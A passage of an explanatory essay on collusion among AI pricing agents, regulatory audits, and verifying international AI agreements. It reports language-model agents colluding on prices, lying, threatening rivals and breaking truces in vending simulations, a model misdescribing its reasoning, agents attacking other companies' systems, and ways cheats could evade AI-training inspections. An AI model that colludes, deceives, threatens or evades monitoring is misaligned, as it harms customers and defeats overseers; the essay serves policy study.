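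The same kind of retaliation could protect the river. Whether it does good or harm depends on whether outsiders benefit from the agents' cooperation.

### Programs that learn not to compete

The idea that pricing programs might learn to collude by themselves emerged around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello gave the best-known demonstration in 2020, when they let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run earnings for each action in each situation.

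In the main experiments there were two sellers and 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each program therefore had 225 situations, and 3,375 entries to learn. After each period it revised the entry it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight it gives later profits. The programs began by trying prices at random and gradually stopped experimenting. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

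Calvano and his colleagues scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is what the sellers would earn if they acted as a monopoly. Two factories that both charge 5 in the example above would score 0.5. The programs mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and with four sellers the score was still 0.56. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices then rose back towards the old level within a few periods.

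An obvious weakness of the experiment is that, in a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take 97 years if they changed prices every hour. Some economists also think that part of the effect comes from programs that stop experimenting too early, rather than from a learned threat of punishment. The cause might matter to a court looking for intent, but customers pay the same prices either way.

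Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs learn not to undercut each other. The researchers may have misclassified some stations, but it is hard to see why such errors would produce this pattern.

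### Language models reach high prices faster

Language models need far less practice. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer claim to have run the first experiments on whether pricing agents built on language models collude without being told to. Their market resembled Calvano's, but the sellers were copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and each run lasted only 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, chose a price, and wrote notes for itself.

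The agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Fish and her colleagues compared two sets of instructions, both of which told the agent to maximise its owner's long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second reminded it that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to considerably higher ones. The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. An owner could write the instruction about profitability in good faith and never learn that it had raised the prices her customers paid.

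A regulator could read the agents' reasoning for signs of a plan to collude, but Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that this can't be a sufficient safeguard by itself. They tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, checking separately whether each model reported its aims honestly and whether its stated reasoning matched how it actually set prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative aim accurately but misdescribed its reasoning. The model whose stated reasoning was most accurate also kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. The reasoning might still be useful as evidence, as a manager's diary is.

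Firms can also keep prices high by dividing up markets, without all of them charging high prices. *Institutional AI* describes earlier work in which firms run by language models with a persistent memory sold several products and divided the markets between them, again without exchanging messages. An authority that compared prices for one product at a time could miss this, because each product might have only one serious seller.

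Collusion may be harder to sustain outside the laboratory. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set part of its domestic fares, but its competitors may use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, and finds that differences in patience undermine collusion. In the factory example, suppose A's agent puts the chance of another day at 0.9 and B's agent puts it at 0.2. B then expects to gain 40 by undercutting today and lose only 25 later, so it cuts its price, however patient A is. Markets with a mix of agents could protect customers for a while without help from the law, unless one supplier's agents come to dominate.

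### Cartels in a simulated vending business

In all of these experiments, the agents saw only each other's prices. When agents can also write to each other, some form ordinary cartels. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model manages a vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there, and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

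Anthropic trained some Claude models in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to Anderson's account for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Claude then began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in the Arena, and the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that the training contributed to "misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

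Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it agreed on prices with its rivals and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they sold below the agreed price. It did stop lying and trying to gain power over competitors, as earlier models had done.

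Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which came out soon afterwards, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed cartels, while Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted one. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The behaviour is therefore not limited to Claude or to one training method.

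Removing the training cost the machine's owner money. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. An owner who looks only at profit has a reason to prefer the model that colludes, and competition could push developers to supply it. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business skills without the misconduct. If that fails, only a penalty would change a profit-seeking owner's preference.

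In one run of a vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later moved towards similar schemes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also broke 11 truces with its rivals. The models often know they are in a simulation, so they might behave better, or more discreetly, in a real business.

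Existing law seems well suited to cartels of this kind. The emails are evidence of an agreement, and a company would struggle to disown what its agent had agreed to. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two parties' electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. A company that relies on this rule to enforce its agent's purchases would have difficulty claiming that its agent's price agreements don't count. Forbidding the conduct is not a defence either. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction under the Sherman Act even though its purchasing agent had acted against instructions. Courts have yet to work out how these rules apply to language models, and prosecutors could use the emails only if someone had kept them.

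### RealPage and the new state laws

The most important case so far concerns RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The software drew on private lease data supplied by competing landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024, claiming that landlords who shared this data and followed the recommendations were no longer competing properly. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and would use private data to train its models only if the data was at least 12 months old. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor and remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents.

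None of this required new science. The lawyers could examine the landlords' contracts with RealPage, and a monitor can check the age of a dataset. But the case depended on the software pooling private data. If every landlord had instead used an agent that read only public advertisements, the lawyers would have had much less to sue over.

A case about Las Vegas hotels shows how hard it can be to challenge shared pricing software under existing law. Guests argued that the hotels had broken the law by licensing pricing software from the same company. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the guests because buying the same software did not, by itself, restrain competition between the hotels.

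Two states have since gone further:

- California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because the person suing no longer has to start with facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.
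- New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing. It forbids landlords to set rents with software that collects information from several landlords and recommends what to charge, and it also applies to those who supply the software. RealPage sued to block it in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are a form of speech.

New York's law is easier to enforce because it bans a kind of product, and an inspector can see whether a landlord uses it. But it also bans recommendations that might have done no harm. California's law covers every industry but applies only where there is an agreement or coercion. Two agents like those Calvano or Fish studied, each working for one seller and watching public prices, would probably break neither law. The law has no test for what these agents do, so a legislature that wanted to forbid it would first have to say how a court could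 recognise it.

### A test based on the seller's own records

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed such a test in 2024, in a paper called *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. It ignores what the sellers agreed or intended, and asks whether a seller's prices make sense for someone who is really competing. The measure is calibrated regret:

1. Take all the periods in which the seller charged a particular price.
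2. Find the one alternative price that would have earned the most over those same periods, holding the rivals' prices as they were.
3. Subtract what the seller actually earned. If no alternative would have done better, the regret for that price is zero.
4. Do the same for every price the seller used, add up the results, and divide by the total number of periods.

A seller passes the test if its regret is close to zero. Suppose factories A and B both charge 6 on six days and 4 on four days. On each of the first six days, A would have earned 40 more by charging 5, and on the other four it could not have done better. Its total regret is 240, or 24 a day, so it fails. If both factories have almost no regret, they must be charging 4 nearly all the time, because at any higher price at least one of them could earn more by cutting its price. The threat of retaliation tomorrow can't justify a high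 price today, because regret is calculated only from each day's profit.

The auditor needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The seller therefore has to vary its prices a little at random and record the probability of each price, the price it chose and the quantity it sold. Suppose factory A charges 5 on one day in 20, and its sales at that price typically vary by 30 customers a day. The auditor needs about 20 such days before a difference of 40 in daily profit stands out from the noise (twice the standard error), which takes about 400 days of records. A chain with many similar shops could collect enough data much sooner. A language model can set prices this way if it gives the probabilities to a small program that draws the price.

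The auditor also has to know the seller's costs, at least roughly. If factory A could pass off its unit cost as 4 instead of 2, charging 6 would appear to earn 100 a day, against 80 at a price of 5 and nothing at 4, so it would pass the audit while colluding. Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang acknowledged this weakness in a 2025 follow-up and suggested that regulators limit the costs a seller may claim to a reasonable range for its industry. This would require accountants with a legal right to see the books. The follow-up also relaxed the requirement for random prices, so a seller no longer has to try every possible price.

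A person who matches a rival's high price without an agreement breaks no current law but would fail the test. Making the test compulsory would change what competition law forbids, and a legislature would have to decide whether to apply it to everyone or only to software. There is a reasonable case for applying it only to software, because a programmer can build an agent that ignores how rivals might retaliate, while a judge can't order a shopkeeper to do the same. The other tools for dealing with market power would still be needed, because a monopolist charging a very high price would pass the test if no other price would earn it more.

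This is the clearest example of a test that exists but that nobody has to use. The researchers have published the kind of method Critch calls for in his argument about governance demands, one that makes it harder for companies to claim that they cannot comply. A legislature would still have to require the records, and an authority would have to employ people who can analyse them. A company has little reason to volunteer for an audit, which can only cost it money unless passing brings some protection from lawsuits.

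### When agents deal across organisations

Anyone can see prices, but when agents buy, sell and negotiate for different companies, a more basic difficulty is finding out whose agent did what. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that agents need shared technical systems outside themselves, much as online shopping needed a secure way to send card details. These systems would tie actions to particular agents and the people responsible for them, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. The proposals include identifiers for agents, ways to link an agent to a legal person, certificates about how an agent behaves, protocols for communication and commitment, incident reports, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

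An identifier would help with the vending cartels by connecting an email to the company behind it, but it would do nothing about agents that keep prices high just by watching each other. A certificate describes only how an agent behaves under the conditions of the test. An agent alone in a market can't collude, and Opus 4.8 would have shown no collusion in any test where nobody invited it to join a cartel. Partly for this reason, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, recommend keeping the rules for individual models and adding rules for how people delegate to agents and how agents deal with one another.

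Who can impose such rules depends on where the agents meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, distinguish three tiers by the least amount of common governance that the agents share:

- Under singular governance one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer processes claims with its own agents. It can change or stop any of them.
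- Under federated governance several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. No member can control the others' agents, and their incentives may conflict.
- In open environments agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Rules come from many separate bodies, if they exist at all.

A company can impose fewer controls itself at each tier. Factory A can make its pumping and sales agents keep logs. If both factories traded water rights on an exchange, the exchange could refuse any agent without an identifier or a deposit. If their agents met on the open internet, neither factory could impose controls on the other's agents, and no one could rely on identifiers unless a law required them.

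Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and describe the gap where nobody can, but they make no policy recommendations. They also leave out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. That limit is sensible for a guide to deploying agents, but it excludes most of the cases that competition authorities handle. For example, a rule that every agent must identify itself does little to stop an owner from registering her agent under a false name.

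Lawmakers also cannot assume that a marketplace will protect its customers, because one that earns commission may gain from higher prices. *Institutional AI* cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

Most of these measures need one group to build them and another to insist on them:

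| Measure | Who must build it | Who must require it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on pooling rivals' private data** | Software companies, which only need to change their products | Legislatures and courts |
| **Records of agents' messages** | Companies that use agents, with their software suppliers | Competition authorities, under a power to demand the records |
| **Audit of calibrated regret** | Researchers design it, and sellers record prices and probabilities | A legislature, since the audit goes beyond present law |
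| **Agent identifiers linked to a legal person** | Developers, identity services and standards bodies | Marketplaces by contract, and legislatures elsewhere |
| **Tests of many agents together** | Developers and independent testers | Regulators, or customers who buy agents |
| **Protocols for commitments and for undoing actions** | Developers, payment companies and standards bodies | Marketplaces, with courts to settle disputes |

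Some of these measures are much closer to ready than others. Any company can already keep its agents' messages, and most would only need to be told for how long. Identifiers mainly require agreement on a standard. Testing many agents together is still a research problem because the result depends on which other agents the testers choose, so a regulator that required such tests today would get reports that nobody could compare.

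### Finding out what the law misses

Researchers could measure how much harm existing law would catch by simulating many markets with agents from different developers. In some markets the agents could email each other, in some they could see only prices, and in some the researchers would instruct them to compete. Experienced competition lawyers would then review the records and decide which markets justified a case under present law. The researchers would calculate the share of the total overcharge that occurred in those markets. If it is 90%, engineers need to do little more than keep good records for the law to work. If it is 20%, most of the harm comes from conduct that the lawyers can't reach, and the case for a statistical audit is strong. The researchers should then run the audit on the same markets and count how many competitive sellers it wrongly accuses, because courts would reject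 a test on appeal if it often condemned honest sellers.

Simulations can't show whether companies change their behaviour when the law changes, but a study of New York's ban could. Economists could compare rents in buildings that used the forbidden software with rents in similar buildings in neighbouring states, before and after December 2025. They would also need to know what the landlords used instead. If rents fell and stayed down, an ordinary ban was enough. If rents stayed high because each landlord had switched to his own agent that watches public listings, the ban would have left open another route to high prices, for which the law has no test.

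## Checking agreements between rival companies and states

New York can take landlords to court for breaking its ban on rent-setting software. But rival states have no court above them, and rival companies often haven't signed anything a court would enforce. An agreement between such parties lasts only while each expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain.

### When a party keeps its word

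The rule behind the regional authority's fine applies to any penalty. Suppose a party gains *g* by cheating, and the others catch it with probability *p*, in which case it loses *L*. It does better by complying when *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. The loss may be a fine, trade sanctions, a damaged reputation, or cheating by rivals in response.

In the river example, where *g* is 1, *L* must be above 5 to deter cheating if the others catch a cheat one time in five, but only above about 1.1 if they catch a cheat nine times in ten. As with the meter and the fine, technical work mostly raises *p*, and politics sets *L*. If *L* is zero, no *p* is high enough to deter cheating.

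Inspectors also sometimes accuse honest parties. If they do so with probability *f*, an honest party loses *f* × *L* on average, so honesty is the better choice only when (*p* − *f*) × *L* is greater than *g*. With *p* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.4, *L* must be more than twice *g*. A sensitive detector that often raises false alarms may therefore deter less than its detection rate suggests.

The parties must also want to join. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that could agree to pause development of the most capable AI systems. In the model, joining is voluntary, monitoring costs money, and either side can advance in secret. Cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

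Each factory earns 3 a season if they cooperate and 1 if they don't, so cooperation is worth 2 to each. Suppose that every 0.1 added to *p* costs each factory 0.3 a season. If the authority can impose a loss of 2, *p* must be just above 0.5. That costs each factory about 1.5, which is less than it gains, so the agreement is worth having. If the authority can impose a loss of only 1.25, *p* must be above 0.8, and monitoring would cost each factory more than 2.4, which is more than it gains. A weak penalty can therefore make an agreement not worth having even when a good enough meter exists.

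### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies. It appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A competitor deciding whether to pause as well would have had to rely mostly on his word that OpenAI had done so.

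On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

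The signatories therefore wanted others to develop ways to raise *p* and to work out who could impose *L*. They proposed no limit and no penalty, which probably helped them attract signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a supportive commentary by thezvi, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and notes the conspicuous absence of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. An agreement that left out a leading developer would give the others a reason to leave.

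The same commentary quotes Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, who expected antitrust problems. Competition law could penalize companies for keeping an agreement, since companies that jointly hold back better products may look like a cartel. A government could remove this risk by granting an exemption or by setting the pace of development itself.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported that month.

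Embedded evaluators could raise *p* considerably, because they could see models that the company has not released. They would affect *L* less, because a company could send them away and face only the reactions of its customers, staff and rivals. But competitors could treat the dismissal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do with a refusal to cooperate.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and for unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again.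 An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

This raises *p*, though mainly for the company's own directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a pass at one company may mean less than a pass at another. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A rival would learn something only if it saw the reports and trusted the auditor.

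The accord adds very little to *L*. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, a company that skipped its audit would risk its reputation, and perhaps a claim that it had misled customers. The accord sets no limit on how fast or how far anyone may develop AI, so a company could pass every audit while racing its rivals.

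Negotiations between governments have produced even fewer commitments that anyone could break. In late September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reports that the next exchange was due by November. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

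An incident channel carries what each side chooses to report, so it does little to expose deliberate secrecy. Shared testing practices could help more, because two countries that test models the same way can later agree on what counts as a dangerous result. Neither government announced a penalty.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the understanding needed to define clearly which decisions must be left to humans. Without that definition, inspectors would have nothing to check. Trump had also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

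By the start of December 2026, these initiatives had improved the flow of information, mostly inside companies, but they had attached almost no penalty to racing and had not reduced what each party expected to gain from it. At the signing of the accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A leader who believes this will put *g* very high. If *g* is 100 instead of 1, then even with *p* at 0.9, *L* must be above 111, and few governments could credibly threaten a loss that large.

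Research could also lower *g*. The signatories of the July letter fear that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. If researchers could show that a secret, hurried project would probably endanger the country running it, cheating would look less attractive, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter it.

### What inspectors could see

An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to limit something measurable. Most proposals choose computing power, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips for months, and chips are relatively easy to count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, grouped by how much help the inspected country must give. Some methods, such as satellite imaging, need no help, others need the country's permission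 to inspect, and a third group depends on rules about the chips themselves.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, ask how such methods could fit together. In their scheme, companies and governments would confidentially declare what chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

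- The chips really did what the declaration describes.
- The declared activity obeys the rules.
- Declared data centres are not also doing something undeclared.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of scattered chips.

The last is like a factory's second intake pipe. A cheat will choose whichever of the four is least likely to be detected. If inspectors would detect a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in five, *p* is about 0.2, and the loss from being caught has to be five times the gain from cheating. Raising the detection rate for false declarations from 0.9 to 0.99 would not reduce the loss required.

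Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points by itself:

| Layer | What inspectors observe | What a cheat could try | What existed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside chips** | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Hack the chip, or use one with a hidden flaw | Some chips have the features, but they are probably hackable |
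| **Taps on connections between chips** | Samples of the data the chips exchange | Encrypt the data, or use links the tap misses | Early research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Sensors outside chips** | Power use and similar signals, plus partial re-runs of declared work | Keep a violation within the margin of error, or fake results | Parts of the method, with unsolved technical problems |
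| **Whistleblower programmes** | Reports from staff | Use a few loyal people and watch them closely | Ready to introduce |
| **Interviews with staff** | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Train staff to lie | Ready to introduce |
| **National intelligence** | Intercepted messages, cyber intelligence, informants | Counterintelligence and strict secrecy | Already in use, though other countries can't easily check the findings |

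The chip records would be the most precise evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has already piloted such security features with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. However, these features were not designed to withstand a government that controls the building and perhaps the chip's manufacturer. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 across its own version of the technology and that of its competitor AMD. Some flaws are built into the hardware, so repairing them means replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million chips at about $120 billion.

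Devices outside the chips avoid some of this trouble because both sides can inspect them, and simple ones could attach to existing equipment. Inspectors would use sensors to measure the power a company's chips consumed and compare it with the total work the company declared. They would also re-run random segments of the declared training to check whether the results roughly matched. These checks could catch a large secret project but might miss one that uses a few per cent of the chips.

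Staff could report violations without any new equipment, but how often they would is unknown. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors. If all 287 knew, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only the 85 knew, it would be 57%, and with ten people it would be 10%. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people an AI project needs, so staff reporting may become less reliable just when countries most want it.

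Three independent layers of checks that each catch a hidden project 40% of the time would together catch it 78% of the time. The layers also protect one another, since a government that tampers with chips needs engineers, who might reveal it. But the gain from combining layers disappears if one trick defeats them all, which is the main reason to test them together.

With some technical tools, the work of engineers and politicians would overlap. Chips could be built to run only work that inspectors have approved, which would prevent cheating instead of exposing it. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controls such a mechanism could abuse it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Choosing those parties would be a political task, and so would persuading a country to buy chips that its rivals could help turn off.

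### Why checking gets harder over time

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines when these schemes would stop working. It covers keeping chips under control, preventing anyone from secretly acquiring new ones, and detecting hidden capacity. As the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, the first task to fail is detecting hidden capacity, where a cheat already has the best chance of succeeding.

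Computing power grows even while an agreement holds. Gan argues that this shortens the time in which others can respond, because a secret project with more chips reaches the frozen frontier sooner. Suppose that a country could catch up in 12 months by secretly using a fixed share of its chips, that its total computing power doubles every year, and that the project keeps only the chips it starts with. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project in any month, the results for *g* = 1 are:

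| Secret project starts | Months needed | Chance of detection before it finishes | *L* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the pause begins** | 12 | 72% | 1.4 |
| **One year later** | 6 | 47% | 2.1 |
| **Two years later** | 3 | 27% | 3.7 |

The same penalty deters less every year, even though the inspectors have not become worse at their job. The parties could respond by raising the penalty, improving the monitoring or limiting the supply of chips. In Gan's calibrated model, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the two sides do matching, verified safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring would prolong cooperation by only months.

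Gan also gives the leading country a reason to worry less about pausing. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

Counting chips also misses better methods of using them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, which may mean restricting research itself. He lists 28 possible ways to check such a restriction, including search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. Some are not ready to use, and he says others may prove undesirable. Banning kinds of research would also intrude much further into people's work than counting chips, so it would meet more political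 resistance.

A limit on computing power may also be the wrong one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on the size of training runs may not capture what policymakers care about. Even if inspectors verified the cap perfectly, a smaller but more capable model could cross the dangerous level. Researchers would need better tests of capability, and governments would have to decide how much danger to accept.

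### What nuclear test monitoring achieved

Nuclear testing is a well-documented case of scientists building the means to verify an agreement long before governments were willing to sign it. In 1958 Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder to detect because their seismic waves could resemble those of small earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

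From 1976, an international group of scientific experts spent two decades designing and trying out a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The treaty's network picks up seismic waves and sound in the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the very small first one.

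The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications have been missing since Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. North Korea never signed, and it kept testing although *p* was close to 1 and the United Nations imposed sanctions after its tests. Either the sanctions were too weak or the government valued the weapons too highly to stop. The treaty is a strong example for the view that these conflicts are political, because decades of successful science did not produce the missing ratifications.

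On the opposing reading, there would have been no comprehensive treaty to ratify without the science. The negotiators of the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they could not agree how to check them. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground tests, but it came into force only in 1990, after the two superpowers had measured explosions at each other's sites and agreed on better verification. In the ratification debate over the 1996 treaty, some senators who opposed it doubted that the monitoring network would catch small tests. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea openly set off a nuclear explosion, so the treaty may have strengthened a norm against testing without being in force.

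This second reading explains more of the historical record. Monitoring determined which agreements were possible, and governments then decided whether to conclude them and how to deal with a state that did not join. The history therefore supports Critch's advice to develop methods before anyone demands them, but not the hope that developing a method will create demand for it.

Verification is politically harder for AI than for nuclear testing because a training run gives off little that outsiders can measure precisely. Seismic waves from nuclear tests cross borders, so scientists could improve their instruments for years while governments argued. Most of the exact methods for checking AI training require access to the chips or the data centre, so a government has to consent before anyone can test them properly. The experts who designed the nuclear monitoring network also had 20 years, whereas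 the kind of AI pause modelled by Gan might not last three.

### Trying to cheat on purpose

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts to evade inspection. A useful pilot could begin inside one country, with two competing companies letting the same inspectors into their data centres. The companies would agree on a harmless stand-in for a forbidden training run. A separate team would hide the stand-in during 20 of 40 periods, without telling the inspectors which ones.

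If the inspectors caught 18 of the 20 and raised two false alarms, *p* − *f* would be 0.8, and a penalty of just over 1.25 times the gain would be enough. If they caught only six, with the same two false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed five times the gain. Later rounds should use fewer chips and fewer people, to find out at what scale detection stops working. The team should also try to defeat several layers with one trick.

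Governments should state what penalty they would accept for themselves before seeing the results, since a government that knows its rival is likely to be caught may favour harsh punishment. If detection is good and they still refuse any penalty, more engineering will not save the agreement. If they accept a serious penalty but the hidden runs go undetected, the agreement needs better detection technology. The White House accord will offer an earlier and cheaper test when an outside auditor first reports a serious failure and the company has to decide whether to delay a profitable model.
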